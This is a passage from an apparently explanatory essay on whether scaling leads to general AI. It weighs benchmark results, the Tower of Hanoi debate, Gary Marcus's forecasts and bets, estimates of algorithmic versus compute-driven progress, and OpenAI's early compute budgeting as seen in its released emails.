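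Irrelevant details like this cut the accuracy of the weakest model by about 65% and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by 17.5%. Changing the numbers caused smaller drops, some of which could be due to chance, and the new numbers were often larger and so harder to work with. The irrelevant details had too large an effect for either chance or harder arithmetic to explain. But a pupil may also assume that a teacher mentions the small kiwis for a reason, and the Apple researchers did not test people.

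Reasoning models later became much more resistant to irrelevant text, though not immune. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev et al., 2025) added unrelated sentences to mathematics problems, including one about how much cats sleep. This raised the error rate of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, from 1.5% to 4.5%. That is a real weakness, but one would expect a much larger increase if models only matched questions to memorized answers.

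### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made steadily harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023. Models that did well with a few disks failed completely by about ten. Near the point of failure they also wrote shorter chains of reasoning, although the length limit allowed longer ones, and giving them the solution procedure didn't help.

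Alex Lawsen, who credited the model Claude Opus as a co-author, answered within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He pointed out that some models had stopped because a full list of moves would be too long, and that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When he asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, models wrote a correct one.

A Spanish group then reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025). Lawsen was right about the river crossings, because models handled more than 100 pairs of travelers when given only solvable puzzles. Apple was partly right about the Tower of Hanoi, because models still had trouble at around eight disks even when they could give their moves a few at a time.

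LeCun's formula for compounding errors fits this case unusually well. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has only a 36% chance of completing 1,023 in a row. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues at the company Cognizant showed one way to avoid this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They asked a small model for one move at a time and repeated each question until one answer led by a set number of votes. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. A person asked to dictate 1,023 moves from memory would probably also lose their place. The puzzles therefore exposed a weakness at carrying out long tasks unaided, but they didn't show that models can't reason.

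### How Marcus's forecasts turned out

In 2018, Marcus wrote that deep learning had no way to learn a word from its definition. He gave no dates for his claims that year, but at least this one was soon refuted. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words, and it used the words correctly in sentences.

Marcus's later forecasts are easier to check. *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4* made seven predictions in December 2022, three months before GPT-4 came out. The table also includes his main forecasts about AI's abilities from *Review of past predictions*, which covers 2025, and from his list for 2026.

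| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 will make foolish errors that are hard to anticipate | Correct |
| Its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world will be unreliable | Correct for GPT-4; later models largely overcame this in mathematics |
| It will often state falsehoods fluently | Correct |
| Programmers won't be able to connect its output reliably to other software | Mostly wrong; OpenAI added a feature for this in June 2023, and AI agents now depend on such connections |
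| It won't be a general intelligence | Correct by most definitions |
| Making models reliably follow human values will remain unsolved | Correct |
| Scaling alone will prove to be only part of the solution, and within a decade the field will combine language models with many other techniques | Open until 2032, though developers already combine pretraining with reinforcement learning and tools |
| No AGI in 2025 | Correct by most definitions |
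| False statements and errors of reasoning will continue through 2025 | Correct |
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Depends on the definition |
| Household robots will be mostly demonstrations in 2026 | Consistent with the low success rates of robots in laboratories |

Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as right. That is a good record, but many of the predictions concerned regulation, copyright suits or driverless cars, and others were that a known flaw would persist for another year. Getting these right doesn't show that he is right about where scaling leads. Marcus also concedes that he was "flat out wrong about investors".

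The bets are better tests because they name tasks. The offer to Musk grew from $100,000 to $500,000 as other experts joined in (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*), but Musk didn't reply. The Next Web (2022) listed the five tasks from easiest to hardest for people, starting with following a movie and ending with translating proofs for a computer. AI has come closest to doing the hardest task, and is furthest from doing one in between, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. reported that its system Gauss had taken three weeks to put a major theorem about prime numbers into computer-checkable form, with some guidance from experts.

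Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, did accept a bet with Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out their terms and lists ten tasks that don't require a body. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus loses $2,000. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to charity. Ordinary adults or experts can do six of the tasks, such as following a new novel or writing a legal brief without inventing a case. The other four are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries and translating arbitrary proofs, which a system must now do for 20 papers out of 20. Even if AI does the first six, Brundage needs two of these four, so the bet may come down to mathematics and science.

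In September, Marcus (2026) wrote tentatively in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model looked impressive and that several reports suggested it was a real advance. As far as he knew, though, no AI had yet done any of the ten tasks. That is a strict reading of the tasks, since a model that solves unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people is at least close to doing the one about learning new video games. The judges have wide discretion and have not ruled.

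### Research mathematics and research judgment

Models may do well on benchmarks drawn from schoolwork because the answers were in their training data. FrontierMath Tier 4 uses unpublished problems written by mathematicians, some of which would take a specialist weeks. The best model solved about 5% when Epoch AI released the benchmark in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% that fall, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% by the following spring. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, reported as 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

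OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and has 28 of the original 48 problems, so it could in principle have trained on them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of those it doesn't. The sets are too small for the difference to mean much, but training on the problems would have raised the score on the ones OpenAI has.

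A model can't find the proof of an open problem in its training data. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old question about networks of points and lines. In September an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven with a million-dollar prize, by proving that the standard equations for moving fluids can break down (Scientific American, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). In August a version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. It did raise the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2% (Anthropic, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026). In November the hypothesis was proved with AI.

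These results show that a system trained to predict human text can do more than repeat what people have already worked out. It is less clear how far they are evidence of general ability. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, objected that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about the procedure or the failure rate behind a batch of new theorems. He wrote that the system could be a step toward AGI or a clever use of a proof checker "with no generality whatsoever". He's right that a theorem alone can't settle this, because feedback in mathematics is the easiest to get and the most certain of any science.

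Work that is difficult because it requires judgment would provide better evidence. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested models and 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each participant designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so programming skill made little difference. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempt on each task, so it needed about 43% as much for the same result. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, they would have matched the best human attempts around mid-2026.

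No proof checker can verify a choice of experiments, so this result is hard to reconcile with "no generality whatsoever". Still, there were only eight tasks, all from the field that AI developers know best. Experiments in AI research also usually give a clear number within hours or days, while a biologist may wait a year and get an ambiguous answer.

### What remains uneven

Leading models differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In the fall of 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured this rate among the questions each model failed to answer correctly. It was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If Astra failed to answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, it would have given about 24 wrong answers and declined to answer about 16.

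Predicting text doesn't seem to make guessing unavoidable, since Google's models guess so much less. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), blame guessing on how developers grade models. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If this explanation is correct, a different reward might fix the problem, but more scale won't.

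Robots have improved much less than AI systems that assist mathematicians. In the RoboJEPA tests, the best system succeeded in 53% of its attempts to pick up an object and put it somewhere else, a task that is easy for a small child. Text contains little information about how hard to grip a cup, and robots collect experience slowly.

Models also don't learn on the job as people do. Developers increasingly work around this with memory in the surrounding software. GPT-5.6, which could prove a famous conjecture, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes this partly to the test software, which discarded the model's reasoning between moves. Keeping that reasoning and summarizing long histories tripled the score. Vellum describes a similar arrangement in OpenAI's coding tool, where Astra keeps notes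 and can search its earlier work. Notes may be enough for a project that lasts days. After a year in a job, a person also has habits and a feel for the work that they could never write down, and it's uncertain how much of this notes can replace.

Language models also still learn from far more text than people do. Even Meta's small Llama 3 model trained on tens of thousands of times as many words as a person hears or reads by 18. Some of that text is probably unnecessary. In the 2023 BabyLM Challenge, researchers trained models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters by 13, and the winner beat some models trained on trillions of words at tests of grammar and basic comprehension. But nobody has produced a strong general reasoner from so little text. The need for so much text hardly matters to users when text is plentiful, but it could matter a great deal in a trade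 or science with few records.

### Verdicts that depend on the definition

Hendrycks and colleagues score each ability out of ten points. Their scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 show where the gaps were in 2025.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
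| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The mathematics score was already at its maximum, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds nothing. ARC-AGI-3 could justify full marks for reasoning about new problems. Retrieval includes six points for not making things up. GPT-5 didn't earn them, and a model that guesses as often as Astra probably wouldn't either. A late-2026 model that earned every other point except the ten for storing memories would score 84, or 90 if it guessed as rarely as Gemini 4 Argon. Software that keeps notes wouldn't necessarily earn the last ten, because Hendrycks and colleagues regard long prompts and search tools as "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability. By this definition, today's models are well past halfway to AGI but can't reach it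 without a new kind of memory. They fall short more clearly under Burnell and colleagues' method, in which a high score in mathematics can't make up for poor learning.

It is unclear whether Astra meets OpenAI's old definition of general intelligence, which was outperforming people at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks. Even a perfect score would not settle the question, because GDPval covers only work done at a computer and much paid work is physical.

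Whether a system meets a definition of AGI based on learning depends on whether its earlier training counts. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. If efficiency means the number of actions taken in a new game, Astra meets the standard in that small domain. If it includes everything a system learned from beforehand, as in Chollet's ratio, trillions of tokens of pretraining count against it. Bach would also say such a system falls short, because he objects to its reading the whole internet first. Agüera y Arcas, who looks only at the range of things a model can do, said years ago that AGI had been reached.

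A model that kept learning for months in a job would change the result under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme and meet much of what Sutskever asks for. It wouldn't persuade Bach unless it had also started from far less text. A competent household robot would matter for OpenAI's definition but wouldn't raise the Hendrycks score, which doesn't measure movement.

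## How much of the progress was scale and how much was new ideas?

Even if today's models count as generally intelligent, that alone doesn't prove supporters of scaling right. Laboratories have multiplied training compute since 2012, but researchers have also found better architectures, better data and new training methods. One way to compare the contributions of scale and new ideas is to measure how much compute the ideas have saved.

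### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is a fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed result. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used AlexNet's accuracy as the fixed result. They trained newer networks on the same photographs and noted when each one matched it. AlexNet went through the photographs 90 times. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed about four passes, 22 times fewer, and each pass took half as many operations, so it needed 44 times less compute.

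The 44-fold gain in efficiency over seven years amounts to a doubling every 16 months. Moore's law made computation about 11 times cheaper over the same period. The 44-fold figure is inexact because AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through its training data. If its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

Researchers combine scale and new ideas in a measure called effective compute, the amount of compute an old method would need to match a new one. From 2012 to 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and the best network of 2018 was 25 times as efficient as AlexNet, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. Compute doubled about 18 times over that period, while efficiency doubled fewer than five times. But this measure covers only results that the old method had already reached. Hernandez and Brown thought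 that new capabilities probably accounted for more of the progress than savings on old ones.

### Estimates for language models

Nobody has retrained the language models of 2012 with modern amounts of compute, so researchers have to estimate their efficiency statistically. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected published results for 231 models and fitted a scaling law with an extra term for the year, to estimate how much more each parameter and token counts in later models. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months.

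From 2014 to 2023, that rate implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, while training compute grew about a millionfold. In a second calculation, which averages over the different orders in which the changes could have happened, scaling accounts for 60–95% of the improvement in prediction and algorithms for 5–40%.

These figures are uncertain. No two models in the data differed 22,000-fold in efficiency, and methods and compute improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. The formula also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. Anson Ho, who led the study, wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that correcting this assumption might make the rate as much as nine times slower, which he called "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". His best guess was still that efficiency across all of training, including the stages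 after pretraining, improves tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the yearly gain at two- to sixfold, and estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year.

Estimates of algorithmic progress are highest for reaching a level of performance that another model has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety institute MIRI, tracks which model reaches each level with the least training compute. Catching up takes little compute partly because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, a 2019 model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Somebody had to train the teacher first, so part of this apparent efficiency depends on earlier scale.

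Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the exam scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and found a similar difference between the best models and the rest. For the highest-scoring models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Those models' training compute had grown nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the field had improved only 7.5-fold. Methods mattered much more for small models, and the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold. Even two models from the same company could differ 40-fold in efficiency. But the best recent model in the comparison was GPT-4.5, so the result doesn't show how much scale contributed to the performance of reasoning models.

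### Ideas that pay off at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the specific ideas behind the 22,000-fold gain. They put older components back into a small modern transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes raised it by less than a factor of two. All the changes together made the small transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Even with generous estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

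The group then trained both architectures at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Hestness and colleagues had found in 2017 that a better architecture shifts a scaling curve without changing its slope. Later improvements to transformers fit this pattern, but the transformer itself had a steeper curve than the LSTM. The table shows what the curves imply for the compute budgets of 2023.

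| Change | Estimated reduction in compute needed |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| From OpenAI's 2020 balance of model size and text to DeepMind's | 3.7 times |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times |
| Total, before rounding | 3,360 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes make up 88% of the total. The 352-fold estimate is the least certain. The largest LSTM had only 20.5 million parameters, and the estimate extrapolates the LSTM curve to more than 100,000 times as much compute. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs, since few researchers have studied how to scale them. Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's gain at only about 7-fold, with a range from 3 to 46.

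If the benefit of an idea does grow with scale, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between the idea and scaling. Suppose a new architecture has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10 in a small model, and by 300 in a model trained with a million times as much compute. A laboratory that adopts the architecture and then scales up gains a factor of 10 from the idea and 30 million from scaling. If it scales up first, it gains a factor of a million from scaling and 300 from the idea. Both orders produce the same model and the same total gain of 300 million. Ho and colleagues averaged the two orders to get a percentage, but neither order is more correct than the other.

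The finding fits Amodei's view that a good architecture removes an obstacle, after which progress comes from compute. It fits the critics' view equally well, because the same spending on LSTMs would have achieved far less. The strong scaling hypothesis applies only once somebody has found a scalable architecture, and by this estimate, finding one contributed more than all the other algorithmic changes combined.

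Annual rates of algorithmic progress are also hard to interpret because they depend on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a mixture-of-experts transformer, in which each token uses only part of the network. Its efficiency relative to LSTMs appears to grow by 63% a year because training runs get larger, while it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. Measured progress can therefore be rapid for years even if nobody invents a new algorithm.

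An idea whose benefit grows with scale may look unremarkable in a small test. This could be a problem for Sutskever's age of research, because he argued that testing a new idea doesn't take the largest computers.

### Better data

Ho and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of better algorithms from that of better data. Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data accounted for most of the progress, and Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model design and a public collection of text, then trained small models on different combinations of design and text. Their largest runs used about a 30,000th of GPT-3's compute. At that scale, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy tests by a factor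 of 12, while switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design cut it by a factor of 3.7.

The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 collection started from a far larger scrape of the web, and its makers trained a classifier to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han suspect that this selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also think new designs helped mainly by keeping large training runs from failing, a benefit that an experiment this small can't show.

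Data quality was one of the core factors in Amodei's memo, so supporters of scaling can credit progress from better data to scaling. Brooks would probably credit it to human ingenuity, because people decided which data to collect and how to filter it.

### What developers added after GPT-3

These estimates mostly cover pretraining, but developers have since added several other stages and abilities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) treats some of them, including training on human feedback, as changes that can't really be expressed as compute savings. Another way to assign credit is to ask who had called for each addition by about 2020.

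**Human feedback.** GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, which was often not what the user wanted. To correct this, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second network to predict which answer people prefer, and use its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. This large gain did not come from scale, but supporters of scaling had proposed the method. Gwern Branwen's bibliography of scaling research lists experiments with it from 2019 and 2020. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 said that scaling up pure prediction would probably reach a limit, and suggested learning an objective from people. Critics had also wanted more reliable models, but most expected to achieve this through built-in knowledge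 or better reasoning.

**Reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check.** Both sides had called for reinforcement learning. *The Scaling Hypothesis* expected developers to plug models like GPT-3 into larger systems as a source of general understanding, and borrowed LeCun's comparison of reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake. Sutton wanted agents to learn from reward without first imitating people. The scalers' order, with pretraining first, was the one that worked. Millidge points out that reinforcement learning became practical once pretrained models were good enough to earn some reward.

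SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its improvements came only from later training. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that leading models gained about 8 points a year on its capabilities index before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterward. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the speedup mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but found none on an unusual programming test that gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

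**Long reasoning.** Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve to earlier GPT models' compute and scores to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a set of PhD-level science questions, the estimate was about nine times what GPT-4o used. Estimates for other models and tests ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. A gain of that size would make reasoning as important as the transformer on some tests, though reasoning barely helped with writing fiction. For one Claude model, the new training and the longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain.

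Critics had seen this gap more clearly than most supporters of scaling. Hassabis wanted machines that plan by imagining what might happen, and Chollet wanted them to search for a solution to each new problem. But Sutton had also recommended search in his essay, and Branwen's list includes a 2021 study of the board game Hex in which ten times as much training could replace 15 times as much search during play. The method that succeeded was also closer to what supporters of scaling would have chosen, because the skill came from reinforcement learning without anyone building a planning module.

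The critics' best claim is about tools. In 2018, and again in the 2020 paper "The Next Decade in AI", Marcus called for systems that combine networks with symbolic parts. GPT-3 usually got long sums wrong, so developers gave models a way to run code, which does the sums correctly every time. A supporter of scaling could have expected a larger network to learn addition properly instead.

### Who gets the credit for a hybrid

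AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with a hand-programmed search. The networks suggested moves and judged positions, and the search used them to look ahead. DeepMind's 2017 paper on a successor, AlphaGo Zero, puts the full system's playing strength at 5,185 on the Elo scale, and its network's at 3,055 when it chose moves without looking ahead. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. Yet *The Scaling Hypothesis* emphasizes that the network alone already played at professional strength.

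Both sides can cite AlphaGo as support, even if they agree on how it works, because they classify search differently. Marcus regards search as symbolic, since it works through explicit moves and positions. Sutton regards it as one of the two general methods that benefit from more computation.

AlphaProof is a more demanding test. Its network writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts or rejects each step and reports what remains to be proved. A search then explores the most promising steps. In July 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. With a companion system for geometry, it reached silver-medal standard. But people had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days.

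In 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard within the contest's time limit, writing their proofs in ordinary language without a proof checker. The symbolic part that had seemed essential in 2024 was therefore not needed to solve such problems, although it may still have helped in training. A checker is still the best way to be certain that a long proof is correct.

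In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus makes his broadest claim, that the field resisted hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems for decades and then adopted one by accident. He bases this on models that write and run code. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported a score of about 25% on a very hard exam without tools and 39% with them. This only partly supports his claim, because the tools included web search, which supplies facts rather than symbolic reasoning.

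According to Scientific American, Sutton told Nature that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with how neural networks learn. Other defenders of scaling accept symbolic tools such as a Python interpreter, but reply that most of a system's ability comes from the general-purpose model. The interpreter contains no knowledge of chemistry or tax law and can't answer questions on its own, whereas the model can still answer most questions without it.

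That reply is right about how the work is divided between networks and symbolic parts, but Marcus had claimed only that networks would need such parts. The evidence favors that claim, at least for long calculations. It doesn't favor the older idea that people must write the symbols. Cyc's staff wrote its rules by hand, whereas a language model writes a new program for each problem and discards it afterward.

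Marcus seems to want something similar. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he praised a hybrid that made plans with nearly 100 times less energy than a language model. He conceded that its designers had built it for one purpose, and said he would prefer a general system that could work out what each task requires. A model that writes its own programs comes close to that. It also avoids Sutton's objection, because nobody writes the program by hand.

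### What 76% of researchers doubted

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is the best-known evidence that most researchers doubt scaling. The survey had 475 respondents; 67% were from academia and 19% from companies, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025). A panel of 24 researchers prepared the accompanying report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

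News reports made the survey's question more specific than it was. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, limits it to language models. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* describes it as being about adding computing power and data to current models. The survey's phrase could cover either, or much more.

The meaning of "current approaches" was also changing while the panel worked. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, so one respondent might have taken the phrase to mean pretraining on more text, while another included reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Doubt that pretraining alone would lead to AGI has held up well, since laboratories did need those additions. Doubt about the broader set of methods looks much weaker now that models trained this way have nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 and proved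 famous conjectures. If the phrase covers every neural network trained by backpropagation, it includes LeCun's JEPA, and a respondent could expect AGI from "current approaches" while agreeing with him that language models won't reach it.

The 76% also includes people with very different expectations. Hassabis suspects that AGI needs one or two more breakthroughs but expects it within about three years. Someone with his view could have answered "unlikely", and so could someone who thought the missing ideas were fifty years away.

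## Why betting on scale made OpenAI need billions, 2015 to 2019

A laboratory that bets on scaling has to buy computers. OpenAI's founders started it as a nonprofit in December 2015 and expected donations to pay for it. By March 2019 they were looking for billions of dollars from investors. Outsiders can follow their reasoning in emails that both sides released after Elon Musk, one of the founders, sued OpenAI and two of the others in 2024.

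Both sides also chose what to release. OpenAI (2024) published the main emails about computing, with some passages blacked out, in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a post that answers Musk's claims. Musk's lawyers selected the court exhibits that GeekWire used for its history of Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of the emails, found a sentence that differs between the court's copy and OpenAI's. OpenAI's tax returns are a useful check because OpenAI didn't prepare them for this lawsuit.

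### How Sutskever changed his mind about computers

In February 2016 Musk wrote that getting a machine to grasp concepts didn't sound very hard, and that linking many deep networks was probably part of the answer. Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, replied that other problems would remain, such as learning without labels and carrying knowledge from one task to another. He thought AI was out of reach because "we lack key ideas", which come from top people. He said computers might also be too slow, but nobody could tell. He thought large computer clusters were well worth getting but would "play a less important role".

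OpenAI, then a nonprofit, spent $11.2 million in 2016, according to ProPublica's summary of its tax returns, *Openai Inc*. Pay made up 59% of the total, and Sutskever received $1.9 million.

By June 2017 Sutskever had reversed the emphasis. A lab with 100 machines can run 100 small experiments at once, or it can use all the machines for one large experiment. In an update to Musk, he wrote that only the first had been practical until recently, so Google's extra machines had given it little advantage over a university. Researchers had since learned to make hundreds of GPUs work together, and could run an experiment 100 times as large in about the same time. He attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly, and estimated that the smallest cluster that could compete was now 10 to 100 times larger than before.

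He gave no calculation for the 95%, but OpenAI was seeing the effect in Dota 2. Each experiment on the one-against-one version already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and adding machines kept improving the results. The full five-against-five game would need experiments at least ten times as large.

A month later, he emailed Musk and Greg Brockman, another founder, asking to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. He expected this to take up to $12 million in capital spending and another $5–6 million in running costs over the next year, together more than one and a half times OpenAI's entire spending in 2016. He thought Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had 100,000 GPUs, 20 times as many as he was asking for. He believed that hardware spending would have to keep growing exponentially, but that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build AGI. He gave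 no growth rate, but if spending had tripled every year from $12 million, the total would have passed $10 billion in the seventh year.

Sutskever still thought that several key ideas were missing. Nobody knew how to build a system that was curious and looked for underlying causes as a scientist does, or one that could apply familiar concepts in unfamiliar situations. But he had changed his mind about how researchers would find these ideas. He argued that breakthroughs come from models that take seven to ten days to train, because people lose track of slower experiments. Faster hardware would therefore bring more ideas within reach. He compared AI to physics, where cleverness can't make up for a particle accelerator that is too small. Although he in effect held the weak scaling hypothesis, he drew up a budget that fit the strong one.

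He favored self-play, in which agents learn by competing with one another. An agent's opponents improve as it does, so the game stays difficult, and simple rules can reward very complex strategies. In January 2018 Brockman still called self-play OpenAI's "credible path". That December, Sam Altman began an update to Musk with Dota and a robot hand. He mentioned language later in the update, hoping OpenAI could generate short stories and build a good dialogue bot the following year. OpenAI's leaders were slow to see which method would benefit most from scale. The case for buying computers still held after they changed methods, because pretraining on text also needed very large training runs.

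### How the forecasts of 2017 turned out

The two emails contain several forecasts with dates, which help to show how far to trust the reasoning behind the budget.

| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Win at one-against-one Dota | July 2017 | A month late; OpenAI's program beat top players in August |
| Completely solve the problem of inputs designed to fool a network | August 2017 | Missed; in 2025 irrelevant sentences could still triple a reasoning model's error rate |
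| Make a robot hand solve a Rubik's Cube, spin a pen or rotate two balls | December 2017 | Missed; a year later Altman still listed all three as future demonstrations |
| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Missed; in the RoboJEPA tests of 2026, the best system managed 53% of pick-and-place attempts |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Missed; AI was proving famous conjectures by 2026 |
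| AI consistently wins programming contests | July 2020 | Missed; in 2022 DeepMind's AlphaCode was about as good as an average contestant |
| Convincing chatbots that can't pass the Turing test | July 2020 | Roughly right; GPT-3 came out that year |
| AGI, if the right algorithm turns up after two to four years of experiments with much faster computers | 2023 to 2025 at the earliest | Missed by most definitions |

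The Rubik's Cube result came well over a year late. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, mentions that OpenAI had not announced it by March 2019. Sutskever usually predicted the direction of progress correctly but misjudged its speed, especially when a machine had to handle physical objects.

He wrongly expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, a gain of at least 10,000-fold. At the same numerical precision, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022 was only about eight times as fast as its leading chip of 2017. Laboratories therefore had to buy more chips to get most of their extra computation, and the bet cost far more than he had forecast. OpenAI later committed to spending $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, 25 times his upper limit for the hardware, though that sum also pays for running models for customers.

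### Why donations could not keep up

If Sutskever was right, an AI laboratory's largest single training run determined what it could discover. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's computers would miss every result that needed a bigger run than its computers could handle, however many small experiments it completed. A laboratory would therefore need a minimum amount of money to compete at all, unlike many charities, which can do about half as much good with half the money.

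Each further improvement of the same size also costs more than the last, as OpenAI's 2020 scaling law implies. Suppose the first training run costs $1 million and each later run takes ten times as much computation as the one before. The last column compares these costs with a donation of $10 million a year.

| Run | Cost | Years of donations needed |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1 million | 0.1 |
| Second | $10 million | 1 |
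| Third | $100 million | 10 |
| Fourth | $1 billion | 100 |

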